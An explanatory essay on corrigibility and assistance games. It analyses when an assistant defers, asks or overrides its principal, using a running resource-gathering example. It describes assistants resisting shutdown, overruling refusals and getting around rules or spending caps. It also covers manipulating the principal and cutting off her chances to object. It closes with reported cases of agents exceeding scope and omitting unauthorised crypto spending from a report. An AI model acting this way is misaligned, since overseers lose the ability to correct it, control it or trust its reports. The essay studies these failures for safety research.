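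How the assistant interprets silence can determine whether it asks. When the principal said nothing about its new account, q fell to about 0.005 if she was likely to object to things she minded, which is low enough for the assistant to gather without asking. If she seldom objected, q fell only to about 0.04, and the assistant still asks. If she left ten statements unread and the assistant mistook each one for a chance to object, it would lower q to about 0.006 and stop asking, when q should have stayed at about 0.04. If gathering lowered the total by 200 for a principal who minded, the threshold for asking would be about 0.0025. All these values of q are above that, so the assistant would ask in every case.

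The assistant could also gather resources without asking first. In the earlier case, where it can give everything back if she minds, gathering first is worth 9 − 5q. At q = 0.05 that is 8.75, compared with 8.4 for asking. The assistant prefers to ask first only when q is above one in six. This favours gathering first whenever the assistant believes it can undo the acquisition, so the outcome depends heavily on whether that belief is correct.

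The assistant asks fewer questions if its principal finds them tiresome. If the penalty for asking is 1 instead of 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.056, and the assistant with q at 0.05 gathers resources without asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a version in which the human first sends the robot a list of her preferences and the robot estimates her utility from them. They prove that if messages carry any penalty and the robot is certain of her utility, deferring to her is never optimal, even when she is perfectly rational. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise messages.

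They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. Robots that kept only their best estimate never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The method of approximating that uncertainty made relatively little difference.

A designer might try to make the assistant more deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this lowers the value the robot provides, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. In the two-date example, suppose the evidence supports a q of 0.01 but the designer sets it to 0.05. The assistant then asks, which is worth 8.48, although gathering without asking would be worth 8.8. If the designer sets q to 0.8, the assistant neither gathers nor asks, and the principal gets 7.

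### A principal who makes mistakes

The inequality assumes that the principal never vetoes a good action or approves a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. A responsible designer wouldn't put an off switch within the child's reach.

To study less extreme cases, they consider a person who errs more often when less is at stake. She lets the action go ahead with probability

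π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly her probability of approving rises with U, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The left term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on U, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The right term is what it would lose if she overrode it at random. A confident robot with an erratic supervisor therefore doesn't wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

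Suppose the principal in the two-date example gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she minds. At q = 0.05, asking and doing as she says is worth 8.4 − 2.8ε, so the assistant asks only if ε is below about 14%. If asking did not itself reduce the payoff, the limit would be about 32%. Above this second limit, the assistant would gather even after she refused, because it would think her refusal too likely to be a mistake to justify stopping.

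*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who orders a robot to take an action in each of many rounds. The robot can obey or do something else. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers her preferences from all her orders and takes the action with the highest average reward. If the second robot's model is correct, it never does worse on average than the obedient one. The two behave identically only if she always gives the best order.

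In these simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed orders only when they were optimal. When the person was more erratic, the robot had more room to improve on their orders but learned more slowly. This timing is awkward for an assistant that accumulates resources, because it may hold a great deal by the time the principal's orders carry the least weight.

Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience for now. One way is for the robot to ignore its prior and act on the preferences that make the person's orders most likely. At the first order, this robot is at least as obedient as any other robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences. Its actions also don't change if it misjudges how error-prone she is, whereas the theoretically optimal robot's actions can. Another way is for the robot to obey every order for a fixed initial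 period.

### Repeated play and many small questions

The off-switch game lasts one round, so a robot that lets the human switch it off gives up no future rounds. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave extend the game to many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the first action is bad, but the second might be good, and 99 rounds remain in which to try it. It therefore stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the second action in the next.

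They fix the problem by giving her a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the robot down. If she tells it to shut down when she could have said "wait", the robot can infer that she has no better use for it. An assistant that asks to invest needs a similar distinction. If the only answers are "yes" and "close down", it may take "close down" to mean only that it shouldn't invest, and propose something else, such as a course in bricklaying.

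People make more mistakes when they evaluate long plans. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking only about small, simple actions, but the number of questions then grows with the number of rounds. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be too annoying to use. If asking has any downside, an optimal robot will sometimes act without asking.

A commenter on their post doubts that small questions are safe. Someone could approve each bit of data that an AI sends over the internet without understanding what the whole message will do. Acquisitions raise the same difficulty. Suppose that gathering in the two-date example consists of 20 equal purchases. At q = 0.05, asking one question about all of them prevents an average loss of 0.9 and causes a loss of 0.5. Asking about each purchase separately would cause a loss of 10, more than the whole project is worth. An assistant that considers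 each purchase on its own expects a question to prevent an average loss of only 0.045, so it asks about none of them. It would do better to ask about the total it expects to hold.

Freedman and Gleave suggest that corrigibility may be a matter of degree, and that a robot that falls short of the strict definition might still avoid catastrophe. In their examples, the robots that disobey mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the proposal that the human rejected. These examples support the suggestion only when the human can say no before the robot acts, which she can't do if the robot skips the question because asking is too burdensome.

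### When the assistant knows things she doesn't

The principal in the original game knows everything relevant to her decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each player have private information. In their example, the human wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant writes code that is compatible with only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

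| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, she can't learn from the question which code it has written. She refuses if she has version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approves if she has version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, so always asking yields an average of 1. The players average 1.75 if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. The optimal assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational.

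If the assistant could tell her which code it had written, she could make the right decision every time, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when the assistant has no useful information of its own, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always waits, and when the human has none, there is one in which it never waits. Between these extremes, giving her more information or letting the players exchange a limited number of messages can make the assistant wait less often. Neither change lowers the payoff from optimal play, even when her veto covers fewer decisions.

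An assistant that manages money may often know more about an investment than the person it serves, while she knows more about how much she could bear to lose. If it can send her only a brief request, it may be best for it to make the safer investments on its own and ask about the dangerous ones. She would then have no say over how much the safe investments add up to, even though she might object to the total.

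### Whether the assistant wants an answer

The inequality for the off-switch game resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average, provided the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that AI systems will meet these conditions.

Some people give extra weight to the worst outcomes and might want their assistants to do the same. Agents that follow some decision rules of this kind can prefer not to learn something because the evidence might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, and a sufficiently advanced AI would probably realise that its own updating could go wrong. Neth points out that any chance of such an error creates some situation in which maximising expected utility means rejecting free information.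 This undermines the guarantee of deference, but it doesn't establish how often such situations would arise.

An assistant that avoids questions may also avoid gathering. In the two-date example, the worst-case planner from *Inverse Reward Design* wouldn't give up any reward to ask. Its worst result from asking is 3.5, which occurs if the principal refuses and the planner then guesses wrong at date 1. The worst result from working is 4, so the planner works without asking.

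Neth's other objection applies even if the assistant values information. Its microphone might turn Alice's "no" into a "yes", or the reverse. Suppose this happens with probability ε in the hotel example with a range of −10 to 90. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε and booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob books without asking if more than about one answer in 82 comes through wrong. A confident assistant will therefore ask only if the channel is very reliable, even if Alice never makes a mistake.

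### Fully updated deference

In the original game, the assistant can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if it had another source, it might disable its off switch, learn from that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same point: deference depends on the assistant's other sources of information and on whether its uncertainty is well calibrated. Suppose the principal's old letters in the two-date example would reveal whether she minds, and reading them reduces the value by only 0.2. At q = 0.05, reading the letters is worth 8.7 and asking is worth 8.4, so the assistant reads them unless her reward includes a large enough penalty for doing so.

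An assistant with nothing left to learn has no reason to defer. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference. If the assistant has concluded that q is 0, it values asking at 8.5 and gathering at 9, so it gathers without asking, even if she strongly objects.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the argument with an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch, so the AI rules out that theory. It could still guess wrong between the other two, and letting the programmer switch it off might serve people's real goal better than guessing. But the AI expects to do better still by resisting, finding out which theory is right, and acting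 on it.

In an exchange with Yudkowsky included in the post, Stuart Russell objects that the example makes the AI absolutely certain of something completely wrong, which could happen only if its prior ruled out everything people actually want. He argues that if the prior excluded the exact truth but included something very close to it, people would probably still do far better than they could alone. He adds that an AI that planned to keep observing would have to announce this plan and give people the chance to stop it, unless it was sure that observing was harmless.

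Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. The AI can also foresee that moment, and will protect itself now so that it can act later. This point matters most for resources, because money and influence that people can't take back would protect it well. He also expects that any learning rule people know how to state today would leave the AI with an average goal far from human values.

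The two agree that even an assistant with a perfect model of its principal no longer needs her veto once it has learned what she wants, and that if the assistant is right, losing the veto does her no harm as measured by her own reward. They disagree about how likely the assistant is to settle on a wrong answer that no further evidence will correct.

Some defenders of assistance games accept that a well-specified assistant would sometimes refuse to be switched off, and think it should. If a toddler wishes her parents dead during a tantrum, parents who care about her will not grant the wish. By the same reasoning, an assistant that knows its principal doesn't really mind it having savings should keep them when she panics and orders it to give them all away.

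Critics answer that this leaves very little room for error, because a small mistake in the assistant's model could give it a slightly wrong goal, and people could no longer switch it off. Defenders concede that this counts against assistance games, but they doubt that a small mistake would easily produce an assistant willing to murder people, because there is so much evidence that people don't want that. As the previous section's examples showed, there is far less evidence about how much money an assistant may hold, so this argument is less reassuring about resources.

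In the two-date example, suppose the assistant is sure that a refusal was a mistake and overrules it. The principal gains 2 if the assistant is right and loses 18 if it is wrong. Overruling helps her on average only if assistants this sure are right more than 90% of the time. The assistant can't use its own estimate to check this, because by that estimate it is always right.

### Making deference a goal of its own

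Deference in an assistance game depends on what the assistant doesn't know. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead gives the assistant a separate reason to defer, which ranks above being useful. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

1. Deference: 1 for waiting for the human's decision, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
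2. Switch access: a penalty for any change in the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: 1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well various other goals are doing.
5. The ordinary task.

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer. In the two-date example, task totals run from −11 to 9. If the task has a weight of 1 and deference has a weight of 50, an assistant that acts without permission loses 100 points on deference and can gain at most 20 on the task. Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game with private information on both sides, every optimal policy waits whenever it can. This holds even if the assistant is certain what the human wants or thinks she often makes mistakes, so the problem of fully updated deference doesn't arise in that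 game.

The low-impact penalty adapts attainable utility preservation, the method behind the conservative agent in the gridworld tests, to an assistant that can't see the whole state:

(1/k) Σᵢ | E_b[uᵢ(S)] − E_b′[uᵢ(S)] |

Here b is the assistant's belief about the state S before it acts, and b′ is its belief afterwards. The k auxiliary utilities uᵢ, each between 0 and 1, stand for the other goals. One might measure whether the off switch works or whether the power supply is intact.

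Whether this term discourages gathering depends on which auxiliary utilities the designer chooses. Suppose the only one is the share of a greenhouse that the assistant's account could pay for, and the greenhouse costs three units. Investing one unit and getting back three raises this share from one third to 1, so the penalty is two thirds. If none of the auxiliary utilities depends on money, the assistant can triple its account without any penalty. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether the principal wants the investment. Nayebi's weights give avoiding even a small impact priority over any gain on the task, so an assistant that chose between plans under this rule would avoid a penalized investment even if the principal would be delighted with it.

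An assistant built this way no longer simply maximises its principal's reward, because it waits for her answer even when she would rather not give one. In the two-date example with q = 0.01, asking brings her 8.48, while gathering unasked would have brought 8.8. The assistant also can't save her from her own mistaken refusals, and by the same rule the self-driving car would have to wait for the toddler's decision. In the file-deletion example, if the assistant can't tell her which code it wrote, always waiting brings an average of 1 instead of 1.75. Nayebi's version of the game lets the assistant send messages, which could raise the average to 2.

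Nayebi also proves that neither corrigibility nor net benefit to the human guarantees the other. To guarantee that the average result for the human is at least 0, he assumes that switching off is safe on average and that she always switches the assistant off when, given what she knows, letting it act would be worse. A human who approves every acquisition without reading the request doesn't meet the second condition, even though the assistant asks her each time.

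Designers would also have to build the five scores, probably by training a model on examples. Nayebi shows that small errors in the scores and in the assistant's planning lead to only a small probability of failure in the one-round game. This result requires the learned total to be close to the true total in every possible history of the game, including those that never came up in training. He acknowledges that gathering good enough data is the main remaining problem. For an assistant that accumulates resources, the hardest histories to cover may be those in which it already holds more resources than any assistant in the training data.

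## What follows when the limit is missing from the model

Nayebi's assistant waits for an answer whatever it believes, whereas an assistant that only maximises its principal's reward waits only if it thinks she might have a good reason to refuse. Its designer can accidentally exclude that possibility from its model.

In the two-date example, q is the probability that the principal minds the assistant gathering resources. Suppose the designer's reward space includes people who want a greenhouse and people who want a workshop, but nobody who minds the gathering. Then q is 0, and the assistant gathers without asking. If the principal does mind, the true total is −11, which is 18 less than if the assistant had worked instead.

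If she protests, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that she minds as

q · P(protest | minds) / [q · P(protest | minds) + (1 − q) · P(protest | doesn't mind)]

When q is 0, the probability that she minds stays at 0 however often she protests. Suppose instead that q is tiny but positive, say one in a million, and that a principal who minds always protests, while any other principal protests by mistake 1% of the time. Each independent protest then multiplies the odds that she minds by 100. Three protests raise the probability to about 50%, far above the 10% at which working becomes better than gathering unasked.

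### How the assistant explains a protest

The assistant's probabilities must add up to 1, so a protest raises the probability of whichever remaining hypotheses best predicted it. Suppose the assistant sends the principal a notice each time it acquires something, and thinks there is a 10% chance that she dislikes notices. Someone who dislikes them would protest at half of them, and anyone else would protest at 1% of them by mistake. Her first protest raises the probability that she dislikes notices to about 85%, and her second raises it to more than 99%. The assistant stops sending notices but keeps gathering, so she has less chance to object.

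If the model instead lets the assistant learn how often she makes mistakes, it will conclude from repeated protests that she makes many, and it will give her later orders less weight. If nobody in the model would ever protest, a protest makes Bayes' rule give 0/0, which is undefined. What the assistant does then depends on how its programmers handled the error.

### Carey's shutdown games

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studies an AI system that has the wrong formula for a person's reward. He starts from Milli and colleagues' game of repeated orders and adds a shutdown button that is available in some states and ends the game. The AI knows the correct probabilities for θ, but doesn't know that its formula might be wrong.

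In his example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action brings the person 2 − 52θ and a safe one brings 1, so she wants the risky action only when θ is 0. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. The faulty AI expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it always takes it. When θ is 1, she loses 50. This happens in 5% of cases, which makes her average payoff negative whatever she recommends. With these payoffs, the average would be positive if the chance of the error were below about 6%, so the negative result depends on the error being fairly likely or very harmful.

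Carey then adds various safeguards:

| Safeguard | What the faulty AI does when told to shut down | Can the person get a positive average? |
|---|---|---|
| A button that the AI may ignore | Ignores it | No |
| A hard-coded rule to obey the button | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| The same rule, but the AI can take a route without a button | Takes that route | No |
| The rule plus a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does an AI with the right formula | No, the average is 0 |
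| The rule plus compensation for shutting down, when avoiding the button loses a little reward | Shuts down | Yes |
| The rule plus compensation, when avoiding the button gains a little reward | Avoids the button | No |

The sign error makes the AI expect a gain of 54 from an action that loses 50, and each of the four safeguards has a further weakness. An optional button fails because the AI uses the faulty formula to decide whether to obey. A hard-coded rule fails if the AI can reach its goal without entering a state where the rule applies. A large reward for shutting down gives even an AI without the error a reason to shut down. Compensation, which researchers call utility indifference, gives the AI the same reward for shutting down that it would have expected from continuing. It fails if the AI can gain even slightly by avoiding the button, for example by using the button's parts for something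 else.

The failure of the optional button also occurs with gathering resources. Suppose a sign error turns the loss of 20 for a principal who minds into a gain of 20. The assistant now values gathering at 9 + 20q. When the principal refuses, it correctly concludes that she is more likely to care about its holdings, so it values gathering more.

An assistant can get around rules in this case too, and doing so may be easier. If a rule forbids it to open an account without approval, it can still learn bricklaying or build a second agent to hold the money. Compensation is also likely to fail, because asking the principal lowered the total by 0.5 in the earlier example, so an assistant gains a little by not asking.

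The large reward does less damage with resources than with shutdown. An AI that always shuts down is useless, but an assistant that always turns down resources can still work, for a payoff of 7. However, a successful refusal protects the principal less than a successful shutdown, because the assistant continues to act on its faulty reward after she refuses it money, whereas shutdown ends the game.

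Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failures and a wrong discount rate can cause related ones. For example, an assistant with a discount factor of 0.9 will invest the greenhouse money even if the principal's factor is 0.3 and she would rather have a small greenhouse now.

Checking the model against the person's behaviour doesn't always reveal the error. Milli and colleagues suggested that the robot begin with a period of obedience. In one version, it then acts on its own judgment only if its model has predicted the person's orders well. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts her orders perfectly, then performs the bad action every time. An assistant could make this mistake if its model had a single action called "save" that covered deposits to anyone's account. The person might order it to put money in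 her account every day for a month, and then it would start putting the money in its own account.

Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers could verify and that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. A spending cap in the bank's software would be a similar safeguard for resources. It wouldn't depend on what the assistant believed about its principal, but it would fail if the assistant had a reason to get around it and found a way. Carey thinks researchers could use the CIRL framework to describe a system that has no such reason, although he doesn't construct one.

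### What CIRL guarantees about shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call an AI "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever that would be better for the person, given what she can observe. They prove that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

- The agent can work out her values from what it observes.
- It controls whether it shuts down.
- She never asks it to shut down when letting it continue would be better.
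- It knows everything she has observed, apart from her values.

An assistant whose reward space omits one of her wishes doesn't meet the condition about her values, so the result doesn't protect against that omission.

A shutdown-aligned agent may also manipulate or disobey her. Carey and Everitt give an example in which a person wants one of three actions. The agent can manipulate her into asking for a different one, then infer what she wants from her request. This scores better than leaving her alone. But if the agent is wrong about how manipulation affects her, its average score is −⅔, worse than the 0 from shutting down. An agent that left her alone and did as she asked would average ⅔ in either case.

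They therefore define a stricter property. A "shutdown instructable" AI obeys every request to shut down, ensures that the person makes the request when she should, and never makes itself so indispensable that switching it off would leave her worse off than a neutral baseline. An assistant that managed everything she owned might violate this last requirement even if it never disobeyed her.

Even this property doesn't limit resources directly. Carey and Everitt point out that such an AI might cure cancer while manipulating the person into giving it more computing power. She would still be better off letting it continue, so she would have no reason to shut it down. They also give an algorithm that guarantees the property, but using it requires knowing when shutting down would be better for her. If designers knew her true reward well enough to calculate this, they could have included the missing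 wish in the first place.

### When the missing wish competes with the goal

An omission is more harmful if the assistant can advance its stated goal by sacrificing what the designer left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, and a person wants more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and a shared constraint means that increasing one eventually requires reducing another. The robot has a fixed objective that covers only some of the attributes and always rewards more of those. It keeps raising its score until it is as close to the maximum as it can get.

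"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the state of the world converges, every attribute missing from the robot's objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective. That would raise its score, so the state couldn't have been the final one.

To apply this to a wish for a weak assistant, suppose there are ten units of money. The assistant can use x units for the greenhouse, and the principal has sole control of the other y. Her true reward is √x + √y, but the assistant's objective is only √x. At the start, x is 1 and y is 9, so her reward is 4. As the assistant takes more, her reward rises to about 4.5 when each has five units, then falls to about 3.2 when the assistant has all ten. She benefits from some gathering, but √x keeps rising as the assistant takes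 more, so its objective gives it no reason to stop.

Being unsure of θ doesn't solve this, because if every θ in the reward space omits y, the average reward that the assistant maximises omits y as well. The assistant could learn exactly how much she wants a greenhouse and still take all the money.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the loss can become arbitrarily large. For this to happen, changing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the person, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. In the example, the loss is limited because y can't fall below 0. If the assistant could borrow in the principal's name, y could become negative, and the loss would depend on how much the debt harmed her.

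The result doesn't apply to every omission. If the greenhouse needs only one unit, the assistant gains nothing by taking more. It also has no reason to reduce something that doesn't compete with its objective. And if it has only two rounds to act, the game may end before it has taken much.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, so that any improvement in its objective is a real improvement for the person. In the greenhouse example, this would stop the assistant from gathering at all and leave the total at 4. It would also be hard to do in practice because, they point out, the set of omitted attributes is probably large and unknown.

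The person could instead revise the objective or switch the robot off at regular intervals. In the worst case, where the robot might ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. But if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to react, she can guarantee some improvement. At each step, she should set its objective to include the attributes that matter most to her at the margin. In the example, she would let the assistant gather until each of them had five units and then stop it. Under further assumptions, combining this with the first remedy would lead to the best possible outcome.

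They emphasise that the robot must not interfere with the ability of the person it serves to change its objective. An assistant whose only objective is to maximise √x has a reason to interfere when she tries to stop it at five units, and by then it has five times the money it started with.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider errors in stated rewards largely unavoidable. They argue that AI systems will need to consider which actions human communities regard as wrongful, as people do when a contract leaves something out. This could supply a missing limit if the community already had a suitable rule, such as one against agents moving clients' money into their own accounts. It would help less with limits on the assistant's skills or computing power if people had no settled view on such limits.

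### How small errors create conflict

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano warns that small errors could turn a CIRL assistant into an adversary. The warning applies even if the AI's conclusions about a person's values differ only slightly from what she would conclude on reflection. He thinks such a difference is quite likely because the AI's model will inevitably contain errors.

The two-date example shows how strong this conflict could be. When q is 0, the assistant thinks gathering is worth 2 more than working, so it would give up any amount less than 2 to keep the principal from stopping it. If she minds, gathering makes her 18 worse off, so she would give up any amount less than 18 to stop the assistant.

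Suppose instead that she minds only slightly, so gathering is worth 6.9 to her, not −11. She still prefers that the assistant work rather than gather, and it would try just as hard to prevent her from stopping it, but she would lose only 0.1. A slight error can create a conflict without causing much harm. The error becomes more dangerous if the assistant can keep sacrificing something she values to improve its own score, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

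Christiano thinks agents that follow short-term preferences are more robust to errors. Even if such an agent knows a person's preferences only approximately, it can infer that she would want it to learn them better. He acknowledges that an agent that learns to behave this way could still fail if its learning is unreliable.

### Systems trained by deep learning

Deep learning developers don't usually write down a reward space or a prior. Training searches for a program that performs well on the training examples, and that program then does the reasoning. To behave like a player in an assistance game, the program itself would have to track its uncertainty about what people want and reduce it by observing them.

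Defenders of assistance games acknowledge that training doesn't guarantee a program that reasons like an assistance-game player. Training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs, and programs that reason in many different ways could behave the same on those. Developers don't know how to ensure that they get the right kind.

AssistanceZero has a zero prior of this kind. The problem applies less clearly to a language model, which has no explicit list of possible principals and was probably trained on many texts by people who distrust powerful AI. Such a model may be able to represent the wish for a limit, but it may still not act on that wish.

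Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume less about how a system reasons, since they treat it as a black box. But they assume that it pursues its stated objective as far as it can. A trained system may pursue something else or stop much earlier, so their theorem doesn't predict how far it would go in gathering resources.

Current commercial agents do not solve assistance games, so their behaviour can't confirm or refute these results, but it does show that AI systems sometimes exceed their authority while working for a user. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI says it paused internal access to a model that sometimes did things its users hadn't allowed in order to achieve their goals, and worked to correct this before restoring limited access. It also says its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, a problem an ideal assistance-game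 player wouldn't have. In September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But later that month it decided not to release the next Astra model, which had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, as Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. In a case involving resources, a research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report, according to Ofonagoro's *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (2026). In December, the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна reported in *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* that OpenAI had acknowledged it can't test its models in every situation where they need to behave properly.
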